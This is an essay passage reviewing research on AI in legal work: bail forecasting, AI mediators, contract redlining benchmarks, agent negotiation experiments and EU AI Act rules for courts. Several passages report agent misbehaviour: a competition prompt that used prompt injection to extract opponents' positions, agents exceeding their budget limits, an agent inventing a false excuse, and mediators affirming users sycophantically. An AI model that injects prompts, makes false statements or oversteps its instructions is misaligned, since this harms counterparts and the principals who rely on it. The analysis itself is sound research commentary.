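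A language model may not be good at the forecast either. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested one on the Dane County bail cases, and it made worse decisions than the judges. The result was in their October 2024 preprint, so the model is more than two years old, and newer ones may do better. But reading the file better can improve the forecast only to a limited extent, because the file does not contain what the defendant will do after he leaves the courtroom.

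A judge could reduce anchoring by choosing a provisional sentence before seeing the model's. She could then use the model's proposal as a check. If she had chosen three years for a burglary and the model proposed 14 months, she would have to explain to herself why this burglary was so much worse than others, and she might not be able to.

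## AI in mediation

Li places the mediation of complex disputes among the tasks that resist automation, partly because it takes so much relational judgment. Mediation might still seem safer to automate than judging, because either side can reject a mediator's suggestions or walk out, while a judge can sentence a defendant without his consent.

### How a mediation works

Suppose the landlord and tenant who disagree about the rent and the floor try mediation before trial. The mediator begins by explaining the rules and hearing each side's account. Both sides must believe she is neutral, or they will treat her questions as traps.

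The mediator may then meet each party alone, in what is called a caucus. The tenant might admit that she cannot afford a trial, and the landlord that he wants the matter closed before he sells the flat. Neither would say this in front of the other, so the caucus depends on confidentiality. It also depends on the mediator's ability to read people, because the tenant may talk angrily about the floor when she is really upset that nobody answered her messages about the damp.

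The mediator also reframes what the parties say, turning an accusation into something the other side can respond to. A tenant's "He let me live in mould" might become a question about how quickly a landlord should deal with repairs. This takes tact, since the tenant must still recognise her complaint in the question.

Confidentiality is harder to keep when the mediator proposes terms, because she has to use what she learned in private without revealing it. If she suggests that the tenant pay in instalments, the landlord may guess that the tenant is short of money. When the two sides agree, they usually sign a binding contract, so the mediator needs to tell whether a quiet "fine" means consent or exhaustion.

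A facilitative mediator mostly asks questions and leaves the parties to find their own terms. An evaluative mediator also suggests terms or tells them how a court would probably rule. Evaluation can correct a party's unrealistic expectations, but a tenant without a lawyer may mistake it for a ruling.

### Written disputes and political statements

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, each consisting of four messages between two people. For each dispute, GPT-4o and human annotators separately chose up to three of 13 possible interventions, such as suggesting a break or helping the parties understand each other. Evaluators then compared the choices without knowing which were the model's. They rated the model's choice at least as good as the person's in 62% of cases, and the person's at least as good as the model's in 56%, with ties counted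 in both figures.

The model did better at writing messages. Given the interventions that the annotators had chosen, it wrote messages that evaluators rated at least as good as the human ones in 84% of cases, and better in 60%. The human baseline was weak, because the annotators were co-authors of the paper with no experience of mediation, and they sometimes misread the dispute or said who was at fault. The disputes also ended with the mediator's message, so the study did not show how the parties would respond or whether they would settle.

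In the same year, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published a study in *Science* of the Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground on social and political questions. Group members gave it their opinions privately. It drafted several group statements and ranked them by predicting which the members would prefer. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved towards agreement. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, count this work among the closest precedents for an AI mediator. But endorsing a statement about public policy doesn't require anyone to pay money or give up a claim, whereas the landlord and tenant are arguing over money that only one of them can have.

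### A live argument over a jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators in a live argument between an online seller, played by one of 164 participants, and a customer, played by GPT-4o. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, complained that the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller maintained that the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other.

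GPT-5 mediated 55 of these disputes, untrained people recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. One side walked away in 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none. With groups this small, chance could easily produce such differences.

The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before it intervened to 0.18 just after, while human mediators had no significant effect. But another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings only moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness.

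GPT-5 also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it might propose that the customer return the jersey for a full refund, pay the postage and update the review. Hale and Gratch think this makes language models natural evaluative mediators, even though the prompt told the model to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The AI mediator may have helped people find better deals when their priorities differed, but the effect on their combined score narrowly missed statistical significance.

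The participants had divided 100 points among the issues, so both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each one. A real mediator has to learn this by gaining people's trust, so the experiment left out much of the work of building relationships.

### Talking to each side alone

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested the private conversation that prepares a person for mediation. Mediators often skip this conversation. In a survey the paper cites, 34% of mediators skipped it in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

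In one study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and noise. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 of them with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95.

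However, 37% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, about twice the professionals' rate. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important. The AI may therefore have hardened students' positions, which a preparatory talk is supposed to loosen. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say something similar happens in real cases, where clients who use AI develop unrealistic expectations that make cases harder to settle.

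Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%, slightly below the professionals' rate. The students' trust rose by less than before, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small, but the first version may have seemed trustworthy partly because it agreed with people.

In a study by Yang and Nyarko, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web address. In one group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side confidentially after the bargaining and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for those who kept their original deals.

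The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added practical terms, such as when payment was due and who would handle the transfer. Yang and Nyarko explain that people might be franker once the price is fixed. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it during price negotiations, because the seller could hold out for more, but can safely mention it afterward.

Some of the extra satisfaction may have come just from the attention of an interview, which the other group didn't have. The method also suits a sale better than a lawsuit. The landlord and tenant have no agreed price to fall back on, and the landlord can use the tenant's lack of money to advantage until they settle.

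### Real parties

In 2019 a tool called Smartsettle ONE settled a dispute over unpaid counselling fees after earlier mediation had failed. Each side made private offers, and an algorithm nudged them towards a settlement, rewarding whoever moved quickly (Bailey, 2019, *Robot Mediator Settles Court Case for the First Time*). This method works when the only question is how much to pay.

The best evidence from real lawsuits comes from *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2024), a study that gave people in Mexico City's largest labour court personalised predictions of how their cases would end. The predictions doubled settlement rates, but only when the worker was there to receive them. According to the research network J-PAL, the first phase, in 2016, covered 1,097 cases. J-PAL also reports that offering the parties a conciliator, whose role resembles a mediator's,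 nearly doubled immediate settlements, and that both measures seem to have increased payments to workers.

Much of what kept these people from settling may have been missing information, which software can supply. The role of the worker's presence is harder to interpret. Sadka and colleagues point to problems between workers and their private lawyers, who may earn more from a trial and have little reason to pass on a prediction that favours settling.

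Two newer trials could provide more evidence on AI. In *AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation*, Seira (2025) planned to compare a language model with law students as a source of legal information for more than 4,000 dismissed workers in Mexico City. In *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, Huang, Liu and Tang (2024) planned to study 5,000 loan disputes in China and, in half of them, give the human mediators a prediction of whether the case would settle. These predictions could be self-fulfilling if mediators put less effort into cases with poor odds. Neither trial's registration lists results.

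Companies already offer AI mediators for real disputes. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes Adri, which the lawyer Renee Jackson built at Dyspute.ai. Adri interviews each side in a private chat and then immediately proposes a settlement. The parties vote on it, give private feedback and receive revised proposals. The first version involved no people other than the parties, but many testers said they would be more comfortable with a human somewhere in the process. Since January 2026 Dyspute.ai has sold the service to mediators, who can watch each case and step in.

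No settlement rate for Adri appears to be public yet, and a rate alone would be hard to interpret. Court News Ohio's *Settlement Week Successes Expand* reports that 71% of cases in the state's 2025 settlement weeks reached at least a partial settlement. The settlement rate in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's mediation programme fell from 68% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. If one court's rate can change that much in a year, an AI mediator's results will mean little unless researchers randomly assign similar cases to human mediators.

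### Whether a mediator has to be sincere

Li's main argument against automating such work comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that when people try to understand each other, each speaker claims to be comprehensible, truthful about the facts, justified in speaking that way, and sincere. Li thinks AI can approximate the first three but cannot be sincere because it has no inner life. On this view, a chatbot that tells the tenant it understands her frustration is only imitating someone who does. Li adds that trust and saving face exist between people and change from moment to moment, so a machine cannot work them out by modelling each person separately.

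People do not necessarily notice the difference in blind comparisons. Tan and colleagues also had evaluators judge empathy, and on every criterion the evaluators rated the model's messages at least as good as the human ones in at least 80% of cases. This doesn't refute Li, who accepts that AI can simulate sincerity. The evaluators were also reading other people's disputes, without being told which messages came from a machine.

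People are warier when they know they are dealing with AI, at least at first. In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2025) ran an online experiment on court-connected mediation with 1,000 people. Their initial scepticism about AI fell notably once they had gone through the process and seen the proposed settlement. People may also find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing. Yang and Nyarko cite one study in which people disclosed more when they thought their interviewer was a computer, though another found no difference.

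A field experiment on debt collection is more favourable to Li. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied phone calls urging borrowers to repay overdue loans and found AI callers substantially less effective than people. Human callers who took over after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise made to a machine.

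If so, people might settle with an AI mediator and then fail to pay. Hale and Gratch, Bergen and Kraus, and Yang and Nyarko did not follow anyone long enough to find out. But a tenant who settles makes her promise to the landlord, not the mediator, and the landlord can enforce it in court.

The same distinction weakens Li's argument. If the landlord apologises for ignoring the damp, the tenant will want him to mean it, but whoever passes on the apology doesn't need to feel sorry. The parties mainly need a mediator to keep their secrets and not favour either side, and good rules and software design can provide some of that. Li is more persuasive about disputes between people who must keep dealing with each other, such as separated parents. They may need a mediator whose good opinion they care about, and few people would be ashamed to behave badly in front of a chatbot.

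India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, is firmer about the limits of AI. *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that he also warned against using AI to predict how mediations will turn out. The Mexican results suggest that a related use, predicting how the lawsuit itself will end, can help the weaker side.

### Disputes too small for a mediator

Jackson built Adri for disputes such as a withheld deposit or a refund that never came, where a human mediator would often cost more than the claim is worth. Without an AI mediator, people in these disputes would usually have no mediator. A tool that is worse than a good professional could still be useful to them, particularly as they can reject its proposals.

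That freedom is less useful to a person with no other way of getting paid. A tenant who can't afford to sue gains nothing by walking out, and the landlord may know it. Adri also does no legal analysis and looks only for terms that both sides might accept. If the law entitles the tenant to her whole deposit but nobody has told her, a proposal to split it may look fair to her. Jackson leaves out legal predictions for a good reason, because language models tend to overestimate the strength of anyone's case, but the omission favours whichever side already knows the law.

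Adri's voting system can put further pressure on the weaker side. Suppose the tenant wants $2,000 back and Adri proposes $1,200. She needs the money and votes yes, and the landlord votes no. Each can see how the other voted, so he now knows she would take $1,200 and can bargain down from there. Human mediators usually keep such votes secret. Jackson says her company is open with users about the difference, but a desperate tenant may still not think through what her vote reveals.

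### Secrets and coercion

An AI mediator with access to both sides' private interviews can also leak what they said. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the model that wrote the proposals received the transcripts of both interviews. Such a model's proposals can reveal what is in the transcripts without quoting them, just as a human mediator's suggestion of instalments can. Bergen and Kraus avoided the problem by giving their system no information about the other roommates, but this meant it could not find trades that depended on what those roommates wanted.

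Software also lets more people read the conversation. The mediator supervising a case on Dyspute.ai can "see literally everything", including the private chats and feedback. A party in an ordinary caucus expects the mediator to hear what she says, but someone typing to Adri may forget that a person can read it.

Coercion is the most serious danger, especially between separating couples. Jason Ward argues in *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (CBA National Magazine, 2026) that Canadian courts already have almost everything they need to host AI-assisted family mediation. *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* (Family Law) reports a more cautious view.

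A woman whose former partner has abused her may agree to whatever he wants because she is afraid of him. A mediator who meets her alone can ask about the abuse and watch how she answers, although human mediators miss abuse too. A chat program cannot detect whether he is standing behind her or whether she is the one typing. Dyspute.ai checks messages for abusive language, but he may threaten her elsewhere.

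Dyspute.ai's division of work between Adri and its supervisors could make such a case harder to notice. The software alerts the supervisor when someone has not responded for three days, and Jackson suggests leaving alone the cases that are going smoothly. If a frightened person politely accepted the first proposal, the case would seem to be going smoothly. The experiments with AI mediators could not test for this, because they used strangers or invented opponents with little at stake. In family cases, a trained person could speak to each partner alone before the software proposes anything, and call again if one of them gives in unusually fast.

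## AI in contract review and negotiation

Unlike a mediator, a negotiator works for one side and may gain at the other's expense. Li puts bespoke contract negotiation among the tasks that are hard to automate, and standard contract analysis near the middle of the list. An ordinary business deal usually involves both.

Suppose a flooring company wants to buy oak boards from a sawmill for a year, and the mill sends its standard contract. The company has a playbook that lists the terms it normally accepts, such as paying 60 days after delivery and having the mill's liability for bad boards cover at least a year's orders. Someone has to compare the contract with the playbook, mark up the changes the company wants (called redlining), and negotiate with the mill until both sides sign.

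### From checking clauses to choosing which to contest

Checking a contract against a playbook has definite answers. If the draft requires payment in 30 days and the playbook specifies 60, any two competent readers will see the mismatch. *ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 language models on a similar task, often given to junior staff, of finding the clauses that bear on 41 categories of legal risk. *ContractScrub* is a benchmark for the final check before signing, which also has definite answers because it looks for slips such as a defined term used in the wrong sense.

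Some of this work doesn't need a language model. Uber negotiates thousands of contracts a year, and its redlining tool applies fixed rules to the terms the company never negotiates, according to FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026). For everything else, the tool looks up lawyers' past decisions and proposes accepting, rejecting or revising the other side's edit. A lawyer decides on every proposal. Uber reports that the tool cut average review time by more than 20% and that its judgments are 91% accurate, but FORSMILE points out that Uber does not explain what it compared them with.

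Suppose the mill's draft also limits its liability to $10,000. It is easy to see that this falls short of the playbook, but harder to decide how much it matters and what to propose instead. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on an AI model for Japanese law, tests this step. A model receives a scenario and one clause from the other side, and has to list the risks, suggest negotiating points and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 covered about 48% of the points in a checklist based on official commentary. Its advice outside the checklist could still be sound, since the commentary may leave out concerns that a lawyer could sensibly raise.

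RedlineBench, a test by the contract-law firm Crosby and the AI training-data company micro1, measures how well AI models edit contracts during a negotiation. Lawyers negotiated three invented software contracts over four turns and wrote down at each turn what a good redline should do. Four AI models then took over at each stage, and three other models graded their edits against the lawyers' criteria. GPT-5.5 came first with 50.5%, and the rest scored between 44% and 47%. The lawyers have no comparable score because their own work served as the answer key.

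The lawyers agreed most when they had a clean draft and had to choose what to change. Once the other side had replied, they agreed less about which issues mattered, so the reference answer became less clear. If the mill offers to raise its liability limit to $50,000, the right response depends on how badly the company needs the boards and what else the mill has conceded, and the contract contains neither fact.

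The models did worst on the opening turn, where the lawyers agreed, scoring between 18% and 30%, compared with between 50% and 59% on later turns. Choosing a few important problems in a long, clean document seems to be harder for them than responding to problems that someone else has marked. On later turns the models accepted nearly everything, so a flooring company that used one to negotiate would get a signed contract quickly, but largely on the mill's terms. Accepting so much also inflated their later scores. They met 80 to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6 to 50% of those that called for rejecting one.

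The models' edits were also clumsier, often replacing large parts of a paragraph. Their changes averaged between 318 and 518 characters, compared with 101 for the lawyers'. A long replacement gives the mill more to read and object to. micro1 has a commercial interest in showing that models need more expert training, and newer models may do better. But the preference for agreement was large and appeared in all four models.

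### AI and lawyers on the same contracts

LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the broadest recent comparison of AI tools with lawyers, a LegalBenchmarks.ai study in which 13 tools and a group of in-house lawyers did the same 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers, who averaged ten years' experience, produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%, and the best lawyer 70%.

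The best tool's lead over the best human result is one task, with 22 reliable drafts out of 30 against 21. The human group also seems to have been tiny. The 13 tools produced 390 of the study's 450 drafts, which leaves two human drafts per task. The percentages would fit two lawyers who each did all 30 tasks, one producing 21 reliable drafts and the other 13.

The tools and the lawyers made different kinds of mistakes. Every tool correctly copied a 10% penalty into a contract, while one lawyer wrote 9%. In high-risk tasks, specialised legal tools included a warning in 83% of drafts and the lawyers included none, although an in-house lawyer might raise a concern with a colleague instead of putting it in the draft. The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side, which is consistent with RedlineBench, where the models readily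 agreed. LawNext names no funder. HumanSignal, a company that helped with the evaluation, describes LegalBenchmarks.ai as a community initiative of more than 500 legal and AI professionals.

In early 2025, lawyers still beat AI tools at redlining in a Vals AI test that used material from law firms, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. A newer result suggests that the gap has closed. In April 2026, three lawyers scored redlines of 19 real contracts without knowing who had made them. A senior lawyer from a large firm averaged 4.56, the contract tool Ivo 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50, according to Leong, in *Independent benchmark study*. The senior lawyer took about half an hour per contract, and Ivo took under three minutes.

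Despite the title, Ivo itself ran the study, and Leong's article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The study's single lawyer can't represent the profession. Ivo reports the scores as out of 10, so the judges apparently gave both the lawyer and the winning tool less than half marks.

### Creating and claiming value

Suppose the mill will take no less than $80 per square metre for its boards and the company will pay no more than $100. Negotiators call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the $20 difference is the surplus. A price of $90 splits the surplus equally, while $95 gives the mill $15 and the company $5. Moving the price within this range changes only how the surplus is divided, and getting a larger share is called claiming value.

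Creating value means making the surplus larger, usually by trading things that the two sides value differently. Suppose delivery within a week costs the mill $3 per square metre but is worth $10 to the company, which has builders waiting. A higher liability limit is worth another $4 to the company and costs the mill $1 if its insurance already covers most of the risk, or $9 if not.

| Terms | Least the mill will take | Most the company will pay | Surplus |
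|---|---|---|---|
| Boards only | $80 | $100 | $20 |
| Boards and fast delivery | $83 | $110 | $27 |
| Fast delivery and higher liability, mill insured | $84 | $114 | $30 |
| Fast delivery and higher liability, mill not insured | $92 | $114 | $22 |

With fast delivery at $95, the mill gains $12 and the company $15, so both do better than if they had split the original surplus equally. But the mill may hide how little fast delivery costs it, just as a buyer in Yang and Nyarko's study might hide an urgent deadline until the price was set.

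Someone who knew all these figures could work out that the contract should include fast delivery, and should include the higher liability limit only if the mill has insurance. But the price has no reference answer. With fast delivery, either $84 or $109 would leave each side better off than no deal, and no further information would show which is right.

Researchers can nevertheless score a negotiation in an experiment, because they set both sides' limits themselves and can calculate how much of the surplus each negotiator got. The flooring company can't do this, because it will probably never learn that the mill would have taken $80.

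### The MIT competition

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an MIT team invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. The resulting agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, bargained with one another in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario, the sale of a chair, involved only price. The others, a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues and so left room for creating value. The rankings took account of how much value an agent claimed and created, how satisfied its counterpart was and how quickly it reached agreement.

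The best all-round prompt required its agent to prepare before speaking by setting out its goals, valuing each item, setting a walk-away price, guessing what the other side wanted and comparing strategies. The prompt also included safeguards to keep these notes from the counterpart. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Negotiation teachers have long recommended the same preparation, which busy people may skip but an agent can do every time.

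The prompt that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a trick that would not work on a person, in which one model mistakes text from another for an instruction. The prompt's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation. The opposing agents revealed their positions, and the agent using the prompt then replied "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they proposed anything worse for it. It did not win the overall prize because its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%.

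Vaccaro's team also had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often, which is largely why they earned more in the scenarios with several issues. When they did reach a deal, though, warm agents got less out of it. Dominant agents got more, but their dominance somewhat reduced the value the two sides created together. A warm agent might therefore suit a flooring company that urgently needs this mill's oak, while a dominant one might suit a company with three other mills to choose from.

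These effects are correlations, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have been better negotiators in other ways. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model even by 2025 standards. The finding still complicates Li's view that relational work needs sincerity, because friendly language was associated with different results between two programs, whether or not either felt anything. However, each negotiation was a single encounter, so reputation played no part.

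### Agents of unequal strength

Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, but a small flooring company may use a cheaper model than a large timber group. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real products, including electronics, cars and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

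Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, got 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 got when selling to itself. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more. The researchers describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures are for the price paid, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If the mill sold its boards for about $82 instead of $95, a 14% drop, its gain would shrink from $15 to about $2.

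Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, while most of the stronger models did so in under 3%. This happened when the budget was low. Zhu's team had deliberately set some budgets below the seller's cost, where the only right answer was to walk away. Other buyers kept haggling after the seller named its final price, until they ran out of turns.

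When given a generous budget, some agents told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller raised its price to match, in some cases above the list price. Even when they didn't reveal their budgets, agents with larger ones tended to accept any price below the limit, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. A company willing to pay $100 may therefore pay more if it gives its agent that limit than if it enters $90, but with the lower limit it may lose a deal it would have accepted at $95.

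All these models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer elementary mistakes. But a gap between stronger and weaker models could persist, since both sides of a market can upgrade.

### Negotiating over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them in an office marketplace without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

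The company also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are sizeable differences given an average price of about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

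People did not seem to notice the difference between the two models, rating their deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Some may have liked the items better, but the result suggests that users can't rely on their own satisfaction to tell whether their agent is weak.

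Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the MIT results on dominance, but differences between the studies may explain it. The MIT competitors spent days refining detailed prompts for a weak model, while the employees gave brief instructions to stronger ones. A market of 69 colleagues is also too small to reveal modest effects.

Companies have also used automated negotiators with real suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that in 2022 Walmart adopted software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Without the software, these suppliers would have had little or no negotiation, like the people with small claims whom Dyspute.ai wants to serve.

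### What a bespoke deal adds

In most of these experiments, each agent started with fixed goals, but a real client often discovers what it wants during the negotiation. The flooring company might begin by caring only about price, then learn that the mill has been late with other customers and decide that delivery matters more. An agent can ask about this, but only if it recognises that the question has come up. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard that he already owned. That mistake mainly reflects limited ability, and longer interviews would help. But deciding whether to give up $5 a square metre for safer delivery is also a matter of authority, and the company has to choose because it bears the consequences.

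Repeated dealings also limit the value of negotiating ability. If a buyer forces the mill down to $81 this year, the mill may fill that buyer's orders last next year. Scoring each negotiation separately rewards such a buyer, and an agent trained or selected on those scores could learn to damage the relationship. A company can instruct its agent to value goodwill, but someone has to judge how much this year's goodwill is worth.

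Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The official comment allows some bluffing, since negotiators do not ordinarily take a remark about the lowest acceptable price as a statement of fact. A seller's lawyer may therefore say that $90 is too low when the seller would take $80, but may not invent a rival buyer who has offered $95. An AI agent can make a false statement without anyone intending it. In Project Deal, one agent explained its slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. That was harmless in a conversation about a day out with a dog, but inventing a rival offer could give the other side grounds to cancel the contract. Better models may invent less, but a lawyer who uses one will still be responsible for what it tells the other side.

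A counterpart who adapts is likely to remain a problem for longer. Prompt injection worked in the MIT competition because the competitors had studied how their opponents' models behaved. If many companies use the same negotiating agent, a counterpart can buy access to it and practise against it thousands of times to find a phrase that makes it concede. Human negotiators have weaknesses too, but an opponent can't rehearse against an exact copy of them. Li does not list adversaries among the main obstacles to automating bespoke negotiation, but they seem to belong there.

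### Who is bound by a bad deal

Authority to bind is the one feature of a bespoke deal that hardly limits automation, because the law already lets software bind the parties. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Li groups bespoke negotiation with sentencing, although a judge can't leave sentencing to a machine the way a company can leave contracting to one.

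If the flooring company's agent agrees to bad terms, the company will usually have to honour them, since the software has no money and no legal personality. The case is harder if the agent agrees to $110 when its instructions set a limit of $100. When a human employee does this, the contract generally still binds the employer if the employer's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the employee had authority. A court could reason the same way about software, because the mill cannot see a limit in the company's prompt. The company might then try to recover its loss from the software's vendor, if the vendor's terms allow it.

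Courts have been reluctant to release people from contracts made by their own programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. It considered what the programmer of the profiting software knew, and found he had not known that anyone would trade at such a price by mistake.

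That test suits programs that, like those, always respond to the same input in the same way. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a line of code that accepts $110. But the test might help the flooring company if the mill had deliberately used prompt injection to extract the company's limit or its consent. The mill's knowledge would then count against it, and the company would have a much stronger argument for cancelling the deal.

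The company can avoid most of these disputes by telling the mill in writing that no terms are binding until a named person signs. It can also enforce the $100 limit with ordinary code that blocks any higher offer, as Uber does with terms it will not negotiate. The person who signs still has to understand what the agent gave away to get the price. After several rounds of concessions, the mill may be unwilling to reopen the liability clause.

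## Rules that sort legal tasks by how far they may be automated

A company can decide how much of a negotiation to leave to software, because it bears the loss from a bad deal. When a judge uses software, the result affects people who never agreed to its use, and lawmakers have started to decide which parts of judicial work AI may do. The European Union and Brazil have adopted rules on this, and India has drafted some. In England, the regulator of solicitors has authorised a law firm that uses an AI system to do its work.

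### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Courts may use high-risk software, but its developer must assess the risks, document how the software works and design it so that people can supervise it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation.

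Two other provisions narrow the high-risk class. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment.

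Recital 61 also calls for the final decision to remain "a human-driven activity". But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and create no duties. No article of the Act bans an AI judge outright, though such software would count as high-risk and so would have to allow human oversight.

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. A European court that drafts rulings with AI today is therefore not yet subject to these duties.

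### Five tasks in one court

Suppose the landlord and tenant who disagree about the floor live in an EU country, and their court is considering AI for several tasks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the European Commission would classify such tools under the Act, although only a court can settle what the Act means.

Anonymising the judgment before publication is the easiest task to classify, because Recital 61 names it as administrative. A mistake could embarrass the tenant but would come too late to change the ruling.

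If the tenant files her defence in Polish, the court may want software to translate it. The Commission gives no example of translation, but it puts software that transcribes hearings outside point 8(a) because the software only records what people said. It does so even though errors in a transcript can affect people's rights. Translation probably belongs outside too, or under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. However, it takes more interpretation than transcription, since a translator may have to choose between "he promised to fix the damp" and "he said he would look at the damp".

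Summarising the evidence is the borderline case. The Commission treats software that builds a chronology from the case file as outside the high-risk class, provided it does not evaluate the material. But it warns that software that summarises a hearing transcript or selects the key arguments could be high-risk. Software that lists the tenant's complaints about damp by date would therefore fall outside the class, but software that writes a page on her three best points might not.

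This line will be hard to apply, because a chronology also depends on someone's view of what matters. If the software leaves out one email about the damp, the judge may think the tenant never complained before she stopped paying. A developer could also argue that a summary is in scope but exempt as preparation. The Commission treats a tool that only extracts facts from claims and groups similar ones this way. If the same product also suggests text for the decision, the Commission assesses the parts together and the product loses the exemption.

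The Commission treats software that drafts rulings as high-risk, with no exemption, even if the ruling only orders payment of a small, undisputed debt. Once the judge has written her own draft, however, software may proofread it, or compare it with the file and list factual points she has missed, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. Both uses are exempt because they improve work a human has already finished. The distinction should also limit anchoring, since the judge writes her draft before she sees the software's output.

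Whether software that proposes a settlement is high-risk depends on who uses it and how. Recital 61 covers tools used by dispute-resolution bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a signed settlement usually does. Software that assesses the landlord's legal claim for a mediation service would therefore probably be high-risk, and an AI arbitrator that drafts binding awards would more clearly be so. Adri, which looks for acceptable terms without legal analysis, is harder to classify because it may still interpret facts. Point 8(a) does not apply if the landlord's own lawyer uses software to work out an offer, because she is acting for a client and not for a court or mediator.

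A developer that relies on an exemption makes the first assessment of whether it applies. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover this self-assessment, the registration of exempt systems and attempts at circumvention. A company selling summaries to courts has an interest in calling them preparatory, so how well the rules work will depend largely on whether anyone checks these assessments.

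### The ban on predicting crime from profiles

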